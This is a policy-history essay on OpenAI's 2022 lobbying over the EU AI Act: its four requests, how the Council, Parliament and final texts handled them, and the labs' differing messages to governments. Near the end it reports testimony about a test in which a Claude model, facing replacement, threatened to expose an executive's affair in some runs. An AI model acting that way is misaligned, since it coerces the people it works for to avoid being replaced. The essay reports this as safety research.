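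Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from all of these requirements. Article 4c exempted any other provider from Article 4b if it had "explicitly excluded any high-risk uses" in its instructions. The provider had to make that exclusion in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Article 4c also required a provider that learned of statistically significant misuse to take all necessary measures to stop it.

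In its White Paper, OpenAI responded to the French consolidated version of 15 June, the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022). That version kept the three articles almost word for word, but no longer required general-purpose providers to describe human oversight measures in their instructions.

The Czech officials who took over in July had other priorities. The Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022) put four large unresolved issues to the member states, none of them general-purpose AI. The Czech draft from July, preserved with Italy's comments as the Council of the EU's *Presidency second compromise text* (2022), did not change Articles 4a to 4c.

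In September, the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022) proposed giving the Commission up to 18 months after the Act came into force to work out how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, taking account of technical feasibility. This was a concession to developers, since it postponed the hardest decisions and left room for lighter versions of the rules. But the starting list of requirements was now longer than France's, with logs and human oversight back on it, and the text kept the clause that cancelled the exemption for foreseeable misuse.

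Parliament was working on its own amendments. *Draft Report* (Benifei and Tudorache, 2022) proposed adding to Annex III systems that generate realistic text, audio or video. The two members leading the work put the report to their committees on 20 April. AlgorithmWatch published a joint assessment of it by civil society groups, following a statement signed by 123 organisations the previous November. The groups urged members to back the amendments that did most for the people affected by AI.

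### Who should carry the duties?

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article for TIME, reported that Google and Microsoft had lobbied EU officials to place the heaviest duties on companies that deliberately applied AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that built general-purpose systems. Their position was close to Slovenia's Article 52a.

On 27 September 2022, four days after the second Czech draft, ten industry associations went further and asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether. In a statement led by the software trade association BSA, they argued that including it would abandon the principle of regulating according to risk, place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI, and badly hurt open-source development in Europe (BSA, 2022).

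This is sensible in one respect, because the same model can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants, and only the company that builds the ranking tool knows what the job is, who is applying, and whether a person checks the results. Some non-profits agreed. Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of free copyright licences, argued in *CC's Engagement on EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that requirements on the makers of general-purpose AI were unnecessary. It reasoned that companies building high-risk products on top of that AI would already have to comply, and that a developer who wanted their business had every incentive to help them.

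Other groups saw a gap in the law. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take on General Purpose AI* described the Commission's silence on these systems as a major loophole for some of the biggest technology companies, and noted that the systems could reproduce biases against women and people of colour or produce disinformation. The Future of Life Institute was concerned about how quickly AI was changing and wanted the Act to be ready for it.

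The CV-ranking company shows why the loophole matters. If GPT-3 had learned to associate certain names with certain jobs, every hiring tool built on it could inherit the fault, and OpenAI was best placed to find it in the training data or correct it in the model. Creative Commons relied on the market to make developers help, but a start-up can't demand much help when it has few suppliers to choose from. Clark told the US Senate that same month that only a small set of developers was training the largest models.

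France's division of duties therefore looks better than either extreme, because it gave the developer those that depend on the model and left most of the rest to the company that knew how people would use the product. Its weakness was that it covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" for something on Annex III, which is true of almost all of them. The industry associations therefore had grounds to complain that the rules would apply to developers with no interest in high-risk work. Whether those developers could avoid the rules depended largely on whether the Article 4c exemption was usable, and that was the subject of OpenAI's first request.

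It is unclear whether DeepMind lobbied on the Act separately from its parent company, or whether Anthropic lobbied at all. Perrigo describes Google's position and mentions neither lab, but this is very weak evidence that they stayed away, because his documents concerned OpenAI's dealings with the EU. DeepMind could have worked through Google's much larger staff. Anthropic had less reason to worry, since it had no product on sale and only about 40 staff when it raised its second funding round. The EU's definition of a medium-sized company allows up to 249 employees, so the French exemption for smaller companies would probably have covered Anthropic.

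### The meeting in June

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, their first such meeting. According to the Commission's record, which Perrigo obtained, OpenAI wanted officials to clarify how the Act classified risk and wanted to know how it could help. Its staff worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk, and that more systems would be classified that way "by default".

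A Commission source who knew about the meeting told Perrigo that officials left with the impression that OpenAI, like the big technology companies, feared overregulation. OpenAI's staff said they knew about the risks and were doing all they could to reduce them. They did not argue that the company should therefore face lighter rules, and the source said they did not tell officials what good regulation should look like.

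The remark about overregulation deserves some caution because its source was anonymous and spoke to a journalist after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. The worry in the written record is easier to trust because it fits the timing of the drafts. Slovenia's draft would have given OpenAI little reason to worry, but France had proposed a replacement for it on 13 May, only weeks before the meeting.

### The White Paper

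OpenAI sent its *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* to Commission and Council officials in September. The company welcomed the Act and described its existing controls. Because customers used GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers, the company could review who signed up and stop repeated abuse. It gave extra scrutiny to "high stakes" applications in law, medicine, politics, finance and civil services. It would not support using GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, but might support using it to suggest text for a job advertisement that a person would review.

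OpenAI wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but acknowledged that people could use the model in high-risk ways. The four requests followed from this position. Three concerned what counted as high-risk or who could be exempt from the resulting duties, and one concerned updates to systems already on the market.

### Looking for misuse without losing the exemption

OpenAI believed that it qualified for the Article 4c exemption because of the protective measures it already had in place. It objected to the clause that cancelled the exemption when a provider had sufficient reasons to think its system might be misused. OpenAI constantly studied how people might misuse its models, so it kept finding such reasons, and a provider could avoid finding them by not looking. The company warned that the clause could encourage providers "to turn a blind eye to potential risks".

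It proposed deleting the clause and giving the exemption to any provider that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, carried out "periodic assessments to understand the possibility of misuse", and took reasonable measures against the risks it found.

The blind-eye argument is partly right. If "sufficient reasons" meant only those a provider had discovered, providers would benefit from not investigating. But OpenAI's quotation of the clause replaced a few words with an ellipsis, and those words required the provider to make its exclusion "in good faith". A company that deliberately avoided finding out how customers used its product would struggle to meet that condition. A court might also have asked what reasons were available to any competent provider, and by 2022 anyone who followed the field had plenty of reasons to think a large language model might be misused.

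That second reading removes the reward for ignorance, but if everyone has sufficient reasons to expect some misuse, nobody qualifies for the exemption. OpenAI came close to saying this when it complained that all its general-purpose systems might fall under the rules "by default". This would have been the better argument to lead with, because it depends much less on how a court interprets the clause.

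OpenAI's replacement wording would have let a provider keep its exemption after finding misuse, as long as it responded reasonably. For example, a provider with 5,000 business customers might forbid them from using its model to screen job applicants. If it checks twice a year, it might find 50 customers doing so anyway and close their accounts. Under the French draft, the provider would then have good reason to expect misuse, so it would lose the exemption and have to meet the Article 4b requirements for the model. Under OpenAI's wording, it would stay exempt if closing the accounts was a reasonable response, even if it found another 50 at each of the next two checks.

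OpenAI did not propose to delete the last part of Article 4c, so the provider would still have had to act against significant misuse. It would also have had to assess periodically whether misuse was occurring, which the French exemption did not clearly require. OpenAI's version was therefore stricter on a company that banned high-risk uses but never checked for them, though more lenient on a company that knew its ban was failing. That company would not have had to document its model for the authorities, check its training data to the Act's standard or complete a conformity assessment. OpenAI also did not propose that anyone outside the company should see the periodic assessments, or say how often they should happen.

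The EU could have removed the incentive to ignore misuse more directly by requiring every provider of general-purpose AI to look for misuse and report what it found. France's draft already required providers without an exemption to identify and manage risks, so this would have meant extending that duty to exempt providers.

Like OpenAI's 2020 proposal on export controls, this one suited a company that kept its model on its own computers. A developer that let people download its model might have found it much harder to show that its measures were reasonable.

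### Realistic text and images

OpenAI's second request was that Parliament drop a proposed Annex III entry from its draft. The entry covered text that "would falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic", along with audio and video that convincingly misrepresented real people. OpenAI feared that this would make both GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E "inherently high-risk", since either could in theory produce such material. It wanted Parliament to rely instead on Article 52, amended if necessary. Providers could then meet their obligations by, for example, watermarking content or remaining able to confirm that their system had generated it.

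OpenAI had a good point about the structure of the law. The rest of Annex III mostly listed settings where a mistake can make someone lose a job, a school place or their liberty, while this entry was about how convincing the output was. Most customers want fluent, natural text from a language model, and much of it is harmless.

OpenAI's case for relying on disclosure was weaker. The company said it could verify that an image came from DALL·E, but it described no equivalent for GPT-3's text, even though text was the first thing the entry covered. It also said that its rules for customers would ensure that "users" knew they were dealing with an AI system. But the people most at risk from fake text are often not users. Someone who generates false product reviews already knows that an AI system wrote them, while the shoppers who read them don't. OpenAI had worried in 2019 about people using GPT-2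 to write fake news, and GPT-3 produced much better text.

Disclosure helps the person who receives a piece of content, if the label survives, but it would not have made the provider examine and reduce the system's dangers before release, as the high-risk requirements would have. OpenAI could fairly say that those requirements were too heavy to apply to every program that writes convincing prose. Parliament left the entry out of the version of the Act it approved in June 2023.

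### Safety updates

A provider had to repeat the conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", meaning a change that affected whether the system met the high-risk requirements or altered its intended purpose. OpenAI worried that this would cause delays, because it released products with tight restrictions, watched how people used them, and adjusted them often. It gave the example of hate speech filters, which need frequent updates as new social movements appear and new insults come into use.

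The company asked for an exemption for changes that a provider made for safety and did not reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the provider later had reason to believe that a change had caused such harm or was likely to cause it, the provider would withdraw the change and complete a new assessment before trying again.

This was the most modest of the four requests. Making a company finish its paperwork before it can fix a known fault benefits nobody. But a change can improve safety in one respect and do damage in another. A stricter hate-speech filter, for example, might block people who quote the insults directed at them, which would restrict their fundamental right to freedom of expression. OpenAI's condition covered that case in principle, but the provider would decide for itself what it reasonably expected, and the safeguard would take effect only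 after people had noticed the harm.

The problem may also have been smaller than OpenAI suggested. The French draft already exempted planned changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider had described them in its first assessment. Perrigo wrote that OpenAI wanted to avoid a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials. For general-purpose systems, however, the Council of the EU draft provided for internal control, in which the provider checks its own technical documentation against the requirements. The length of the assessment would therefore have depended largely on the provider.

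OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the conformity assessment might not apply to it as a general-purpose provider, and that it was thinking of applications that it or its customers might build. OpenAI would be free of the assessment only as long as it kept the Article 4c exemption, because Article 4b required the assessment from every provider without that exemption. The final Act contains no general exemption for safety updates.

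### Job advertisements and exam questions

The last request concerned the scope of two entries in Annex III. The employment entry covered systems for recruiting or selecting people, "notably for advertising vacancies", screening applications and evaluating candidates. The education entry covered systems for assessing students. OpenAI agreed that a system should count as high-risk if it made employment decisions or was a primary input to them. It thought the wording would also cover harmless tools, such as one that drafts exam questions for a teacher to edit. One of its customers was already using GPT-3 to help people write job descriptions.

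A software company might, for example, build a tool that uses GPT-3 to draft job advertisements. A warehouse manager types in "night-shift supervisor, forklift licence, 40 hours", and GPT-3 produces three paragraphs. The manager corrects the pay, deletes a sentence and posts the result. The tool doesn't assess applicants, but because it helps to advertise a vacancy, the software company might have to treat it as high-risk under the existing entry and meet the requirements for risk management, data and documentation.

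OpenAI would also have had a problem, because it had to exclude high-risk uses to keep its exemption under Article 4c. The Czech draft of 23 September changed the wording from "any" high-risk uses to "all" of them. If writing job advertisements was a high-risk use, OpenAI would have had to turn the customer away or accept the Article 4b duties for GPT-3 as a whole. The White Paper does not make this connection, and OpenAI said there only that it disallowed "most" high-risk uses. But the fourth request would have done far more for OpenAI than help a few recruiters, because a narrower Annex III would also have made the exemption easier to keep.

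Under OpenAI's wording, the employment entry would cover systems "intended to make decision regarding the suitability of natural persons for employment", including by screening applications. The manager's tool makes no such decision, so it would not be covered. That seems reasonable, though a job advertisement isn't quite as harmless as OpenAI implied. If GPT-3 tended to describe supervisors in ways that put women off applying, the manager might not notice, because a slant is harder to catch on review than a wrong wage. Women who were put off would also never appear in any record of rejected candidates.

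OpenAI's proposed text was also less strict than its reasoning. The company had accepted that systems that are a primary input to an employment decision should be high-risk, but it left that wording out of its draft. The supplier of a program that scores applicants could argue that the program only advises and the recruiter decides. OpenAI's version of the entry on managing workers also omitted task allocation, which both the Commission and the French presidency had included. Software that assigns shifts or deliveries can determine how much a worker earns. OpenAI gave no reason for the omission, which was unrelated to job advertisements or exam questions.

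The Council had already begun to address the same concern. Under the Czech draft of 15 July, an Annex III system would be high-risk only if its output took effect without human validation, or if the output was more than "purely accessory" to a human decision and could therefore lead to a significant risk. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* reported that the Czechs added this filter because several member states feared that broad wording would catch systems that posed no risk to fundamental rights. Italy supported such a filter but, in its comments on the Council text, called "purely accessory" extremely vague.

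The filter would probably have helped the warehouse manager. He validates the text before posting it, and a draft he can rewrite seems unlikely to pose a significant risk, although somebody could still dispute whether three finished paragraphs are purely accessory to the advertisement. OpenAI knew this draft, because it praised another provision that would let the Commission remove uses from Annex III, but it did not mention the filter. It also asked for a faster way to add newly discovered high-risk uses to the list, which would have made the Act stricter in places. Parliament later added its own exemption for systems that have little effect on decisions.

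### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Before TIME published the White Paper in June 2023, Perrigo showed it to two specialists from digital rights groups, and neither liked it.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarised OpenAI's position as "trust us to self-regulate". He said the company boasted about its safety measures but refused as soon as anyone proposed making them the legal minimum. His criticism is fair to most of the document, in which OpenAI described its own practices at length as a reason to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. It is less fair to the first request, in which OpenAI proposed writing two of those practices, assessing misuse and acting on it, into the Act. However, these would have been conditions for exemption from other duties, not a minimum standard for everyone.

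Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said that OpenAI had used the public benefits of AI "to mask their financial interest in watering down the regulation". OpenAI did have a financial interest, because GPT-3 was its main commercial product and three of its four requests would have reduced the chance that it had to meet the high-risk requirements. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI was masking this interest. It told officials plainly that it was afraid its systems would fall under the rules, and some of its arguments, such as those about job descriptions and urgent safety fixes, would have been reasonable from someone without a financial interest.

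OpenAI replied that EU policymakers had asked it to write the paper, to give an overview of how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft Act in light of that experience. This is plausible, because officials had left the June meeting without knowing what rules the company wanted. But OpenAI chose which provisions to discuss, and for two of them it supplied replacement text that would have narrowed its own obligations.

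## Did that lobbying change the AI Act?

The final AI Act met one of OpenAI's four requests in full and the other three in part, but there is little evidence that its lobbying was the reason. The Council's officials received the White Paper while still redrafting the law, and they rejected two of the requests in the text they finished that autumn. OpenAI later got most of what it wanted, when larger companies and several governments were pressing for similar changes.

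### Three versions of the law

On 18 November 2022, member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the Council of the EU's text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Ministers adopted it on 6 December as their "general approach", their position for negotiations with Parliament.

Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Mondaq's *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act (vote)* (2023), show that members approved the text and then referred it back to committee, which allowed talks with the Council to begin. In his TIME article, Perrigo called it the "final text" of the EU law, although he added that another round of negotiations would follow. Critics who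 said that month that OpenAI had got its way were therefore judging a draft. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, came into force on 1 August 2024.

In the table, "adopted" means only that a text did what OpenAI had asked, whatever the reason.

| OpenAI's request | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers that ban high-risk uses, check for misuse and act on it | Rejected. The ban does not count if the provider has "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused" | Partly adopted. No exemption, but also no rule that a system is high-risk because someone might use it that way | Partly adopted. As in Parliament's text, with separate duties for general-purpose models |
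| Drop the Annex III entry on realistic text, audio and video | Adopted. Annex III has no such entry | Adopted. The entry is gone | Adopted. No entry, but providers must mark generated content |
| Allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment | Rejected. Any change that affects compliance counts, except planned changes to systems that keep learning | Partly adopted. A change counts only if the provider had not planned for it | Partly adopted. As in Parliament's text, with no exemption for unplanned safety fixes |
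| Limit the hiring and education entries to systems with a material effect on people | Partly adopted. Exempts output that is "purely accessory" to a decision | Partly adopted. A listed use is high-risk only if it poses a significant risk of harm | Partly adopted. Exempts narrow and preparatory tasks, but never profiling |

### What happened to the misuse clause

The Council kept the clause that cancelled a provider's exemption if the provider had good reason to expect misuse. OpenAI had asked the Council to replace this clause, but its substitute does not appear in the text. The Council did rewrite the neighbouring duty to act on misuse. France had wanted "all necessary measures" once misuse became statistically significant. The Council softened this to "necessary and proportionate" measures, but made the duty stricter by removing the statistical threshold.

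Parliament instead created a new category for foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* called this perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Providers' duties would include assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing their use of copyrighted training material. These duties would apply to the model itself, so a provider could not avoid them by forbidding customers to use it for hiring. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported the new category.

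The two institutions then had to merge their approaches. The Spanish officials chairing the Council wrote in a note of 28 November 2023, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2023), that both sides seemed to have the same concerns. They proposed duties for general-purpose models and kept part of the Council's old rule. If people could use a general-purpose system directly for even one high-risk purpose, its provider would have to name such purposes and make the system comply with adapted high-risk requirements. No article of the final Act imposes that duty. So 14 months after the White Paper, and less than two weeks before the deal, the negotiators had still not settled the question OpenAI cared about most.

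The final Act's chapter on general-purpose models sets two levels of duties. Every provider must write technical documentation and show it on request to the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission. Providers must also give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of freely available open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

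The second level is for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities or reach could cause harm on a very large scale. Under the Council of the EU text, their providers must also test the models (including by attacking them as an adversary would), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering. The law presumes that a model belongs at this level if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

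GPT-3, the model at the centre of the White Paper, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train. That is roughly a thirtieth of the threshold, so OpenAI would have had only the lighter duties for it. Outside estimates for its successor, GPT-4, are around 2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. GPT-4 would have been well below the November note's threshold of 10²⁶, but OpenAI might still have met the note's second test, which was 10,000 business users in the EU.

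In its first request, OpenAI offered to check for misuse in return for an exemption. For the largest models, the Act instead makes such checks compulsory and offers no exemption. It also leaves providers of these models no advantage in ignoring misuse, because failing to check for it now breaks the law.

Article 25 keeps a small part of the old exemption. If a start-up turns a general-purpose system into a tool for ranking job applicants, the start-up becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original developer must help it comply. The developer is excused if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The article has no clause removing this exemption when the developer expects misuse, but the exemption is much narrower than the one OpenAI wanted. It excuses the developer from helping the start-up, but the developer keeps its duties for the model.

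### Marking, updates and job advertisements

OpenAI got the classification it wanted for generated content, but it also got a new duty. Negotiators strengthened the disclosure rules that OpenAI had asked Parliament to rely on. Article 50 of the final Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Because the requirement covers text, it goes beyond what OpenAI had said it could do.

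The Council's definition of a "substantial modification" was almost the same as the one OpenAI had complained about. The final definition is easier on providers, because a change counts only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment. Suppose a company sells a high-risk system with a filter for abusive language. If its first assessment says that it will add new insults every week and test each update on a fixed set of sentences, it can make those updates without a new assessment. But if a researcher later finds a serious flaw that only retraining the model can fix, the company probably would not have planned for that. It would need a new assessment if the retraining affected compliance, even if the system became much safer. OpenAI had wanted to exempt both kinds of change.

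The fourth request was more successful. By November 2022 the Council had changed the hiring entry from systems for "advertising vacancies" to systems used "to place targeted job advertisements". This wording covers a tool that chooses who sees an advertisement but not one that helps a manager write it. The Council had also changed the education entry to cover systems that "evaluate learning outcomes", which excludes a program that only drafts exam questions. The final Act kept this wording almost unchanged.

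It also replaced the Council's "purely accessory" test with a longer one. Under Article 6(3), a system for one of the listed uses is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve something a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work. The explanatory text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gives software for indexing and searching files as an example of preparatory work.

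The final Act was stricter than OpenAI's draft in two respects. It always treats a system that profiles people as high-risk, which closes the loophole OpenAI's wording had left for programs that score applicants. It also covers task allocation, which OpenAI had left out, if the software bases it on a worker's behaviour or personal traits.

### What a match proves

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told Perrigo that OpenAI "got what they asked for" when Parliament left out the entry on generated content. She was right about the outcome, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's request caused it. In *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008), the political scientist Andreas Dür distinguished three ways to study lobbying: comparing the outcome with what each group wanted, asking participants whom they considered influential, and tracing the decision step by step. The table above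 uses only the first method, which cannot separate influence from luck.

The generated-content entry is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the Act. OpenAI sent its paper to officials at the Commission and the Council, and neither institution could delete a line from Parliament's draft. In early 2023, after OpenAI sent the paper, Benifei and Tudorache, the members leading the work in Parliament, were still proposing to treat systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members of centre-right groups objected that this would cover many harmless activities. They may have heard that objection from OpenAI or another company, but anyone who has used a writing tool could think of it.

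The dates also make it hard to attribute the exemption for systems that only assist a decision to OpenAI. The Czech "purely accessory" filter was already in the Council's draft of 15 July 2022, two months before the White Paper. At its June meeting in Brussels, OpenAI raised only a general worry about classification, according to the record. Daniel Leufer of Access Now said that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI", and Perrigo noted that it entered the Act after OpenAI had raised the matter in September 2022, which is true of Parliament's version.

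OpenAI's best claim to have influenced the Act is probably the small change to the hiring entry. The Council's final text solved exactly the problem the company had raised about job descriptions, but it did not use OpenAI's wording, which would have removed advertisements from the entry altogether. Recruitment companies also had reason to raise the same point, and legislators might have wanted to single out targeted advertisements anyway, because they were a known source of discrimination.

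Many others, including Google, Microsoft and ten industry associations, were also asking for lighter treatment of general-purpose AI. The employers' federation BusinessEurope praised the Council's classification of high-risk systems but was still "gravely troubled" by the Act as a whole. In *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022), the non-profit Creative Commons repeated its call for a tailored approach. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) compared lobbyists' submissions with EU policy on dozens of issues and found that success depended more on the combined strength of everyone on the same side than on any one group. If that held for the AI Act, OpenAI could have contributed to a result that would have been much the same without it.

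The release of ChatGPT explains only some of the changes. The ambassadors had approved the Council's text 12 days earlier, so ChatGPT did not affect the hiring entry, the assistance filter or the survival of the misuse clause. It probably strongly influenced the rules on foundation models, because members of Parliament could now see millions of people using one. Those rules added duties that no earlier draft had contained. In May 2023, when they were already in Parliament's draft, Altman said he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply. He soon withdrew the warning, but his criticisms suggest that he had not got what he asked for.

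Governments also had their own interests. In 2022 they wanted to decide how the high-risk rules would apply to general-purpose systems, and according to the Council of the EU text, its procedure would let them "keep the final say". In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct. France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were also lobbying. The compromise the Council circulated later that month contained "only very limited obligations" for most models and relied on codes of practice. Opposition from three large member states is a more convincing explanation for that than a seven-page paper from the previous year.

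*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, says that compromise was difficult because the legislators disagreed on many points. Their disagreement makes it unlikely that one company's preferences decided the result. OpenAI may have affected a few details, and it gave officials well-argued support for positions that more powerful participants already held.

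### Records that could settle it

The most useful records would be the member states' written comments from October 2022. OpenAI had just sent its paper when the Czech officials asked governments for these comments, after meetings on 22 and 29 September. The officials used them to write the next draft. If one government had proposed replacing the misuse clause with "periodic assessments", or had used job descriptions as its example, that would be good evidence that the paper had reached the negotiations. If several governments had complained about job advertisements before September, OpenAI's best claim to have influenced the Act would look much weaker.

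To look for OpenAI's influence on Parliament, researchers could search the amendments. Members had tabled more than 3,000 by June 2022, and anyone who had already proposed deleting the generated-content entry cannot have got the idea from the White Paper. Copied sentences would be even better evidence. In 2013 the LobbyPlag project compared lobbying papers with amendments to the EU's data protection law and found passages that members had copied word for word. But finding no copied sentences would not rule out OpenAI's influence, since people can pass on an argument without its wording.

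The draft of the final deal in Schoenherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024) labels passages by the institution whose text the negotiators used. These labels can show that a sentence came from the Council, but not who suggested it to the Council. For that, researchers would need notes of meetings with companies, especially from the last weeks of 2023. The notes that journalists have obtained contain little detail. One from 31 March 2023 records that OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features to the Commission and stressed the importance of "learning by operating", its phrase for releasing systems and then adjusting them. This idea was behind OpenAI's request on safety updates, but the note doesn't show that anyone changed the definition as a result.

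Interviews could fill some of the gaps if researchers spoke to people on several sides. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success to their employers and play it down in public, and officials rarely like to say that a company changed their minds.

### Where the provisions stand in late 2026

The EU has already amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force in late July. It postponed the high-risk requirements for Annex III uses, including hiring and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Companies therefore do not yet have to follow most of the rules that OpenAI's fourth request was about. The exemption in Article 6(3) remains, and a provider that relies on it must still document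 its reasons and register the system, but the registration form is now shorter.

The Omnibus did not change the definition of a substantial modification, and its transitional rules may create a new version of OpenAI's old complaint. A high-risk system on the market before December 2027 generally stays outside the requirements until its design changes significantly, with no exception for changes that make it safer. A company that redesigns an old hiring tool to remove a bias could bring it under the full rules, while a competitor's biased tool would stay outside them if left unchanged.

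The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own model. The amended Article 25 specifies the help a developer owes to a company that turns its system into a high-risk one, including information about known failures and access for testing. A developer that has clearly ruled out such uses is still exempt from this duty.

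The duty to mark generated content took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. On 2 December, a new ban also took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not designed for this, its provider breaks the ban only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light. This test resembles the one OpenAI proposed for Article 4c in 2022, but probably by coincidence, because legislators wrote the ban in response to "nudification" apps and tests of reasonable care are common in law.

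## Did the labs tell every government the same thing?

The labs told governments different things, mostly by choosing different issues to raise, and seldom contradicted themselves outright. OpenAI warned Congress about AGI in 2018 and asked the EU in September 2022 to keep GPT-3 out of the high-risk category. Eight months later, it asked the US Senate to consider licences for the most powerful models.

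An empty cell in the table means the lab took no clear position on that point in its testimony, filing or recorded conversations. The last row dates from after 2022 and is there for contrast.

| Lab, audience and date | AGI or catastrophic risk | Binding rules | Rivalry with China | Who carries legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, US Senate, November 2016 | No imminent threat, when asked | | Chinese teams had won an image contest | |
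| DeepMind, UK Parliament, 2016–2018 | Aimed to build a general-purpose learning machine | Supported strong regulation of health technology | | DeepMind, if it failed to make sure its algorithms worked |
| OpenAI, US House, June 2018 | AGI might be close | No new agency needed | Leading countries should coordinate on safety | |
| OpenAI, US House, June 2019 | Prepare for "really powerful AI systems" | "Large-scale regulation" might come up later | | Users, for certain kinds of posts |
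| OpenAI and Microsoft, US Commerce Department, November 2020 | | Restrict particular users and uses | | Exporters, through checks inside their products |
| OpenAI, NIST, 2022 | Alignment failures could pose substantial risks | | | |
| OpenAI, EU, September 2022 | | GPT-3 is not high-risk "by itself" | | Exempt providers that ban high-risk uses and check for misuse |
| Anthropic, US Senate, September 2022 | | "Lightweight regulations", perhaps later | China "continues to close the gap" | |
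| OpenAI, US Senate, May 2023 | Test for capabilities that could destabilise public safety | Licences or registration above a threshold | | Developers of the most powerful models |

The labs were most consistent about testing. From 2016 onwards, OpenAI's witnesses wanted the government to measure AI. Anthropic made the same request in 2022, and the licences OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have depended on tests. Anthropic's staff also made the same request for public computing power to both Britain and the United States in 2022. The labs' message varied much more on AGI, binding rules and China.

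### AGI, and the charge of playing it down

Brockman talked about AGI at length in June 2018, the month OpenAI published its first GPT model. Clark had far more impressive systems to describe in September 2022, but his opening statement to the Senate did not mention AGI. According to the Senate Commerce Committee record, he compared the newest models to "Swiss Army knives" and listed things AI had already done, such as making programmers about 50 percent faster and adding 24 languages to Google's translation service. His written statement added controlling fusion reactors and detecting disease in cassava plants. He mentioned danger mainly as a reason for testing.

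None of OpenAI's four requests to the EU that September concerned alignment, though it had asked NIST a few months earlier to make alignment a guiding principle.

Some people who worry about extreme risks from AI think lab staff have hidden those risks from politicians. One critic cited an exchange in which Senator Cory Booker asked Clark an open-ended question, and Clark answered that his top priority was for the government to deploy AI successfully. The critic complained that Clark had not mentioned AGI, human extinction or misalignment, and concluded that he either did not care much about misalignment or was not being honest with policymakers.

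The exchange took place in May 2024 at the Hill & Valley Forum, a meeting of technology executives and politicians, so it was not testimony and cannot show what Clark told legislators before 2023. The critic's summary also left out that Clark said very powerful systems might have national security misuses and wanted tests to keep products off the market if they could help a non-state actor do harm. Otherwise, he thought, existing law would mostly be enough, and the greatest risk was that America would fail to use AI. He therefore raised the serious danger of deliberate misuse, but not the danger of an AI system that its developers cannot control.

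Anthropic raised that danger in Congress both before and after the exchange. In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might threaten humanity in the long term as it became truly autonomous. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) told a House committee about an experiment in which Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, worked as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, and in some runs it threatened to expose him. Clark said that models from every major lab behaved similarly in tests. A company that wanted to conceal the problem probably would not have told that story. A few months before the Booker exchange, Clark had told Axios (2024) that Anthropic wanted to be "quite honest brokers" with lawmakers, though this was a statement of intent, not a reply to the critic.

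The charge is stronger against Clark's 2022 testimony. Six months later, Anthropic published an essay explaining that its founders thought AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that this would go well. Clark gave no hint of these views in his opening statement. Witnesses had some reason to be careful, since members of Congress tended to respond to the subject by asking about Skynet. But Brockman had discussed AGI soberly in front of a sceptical panel in 2018.

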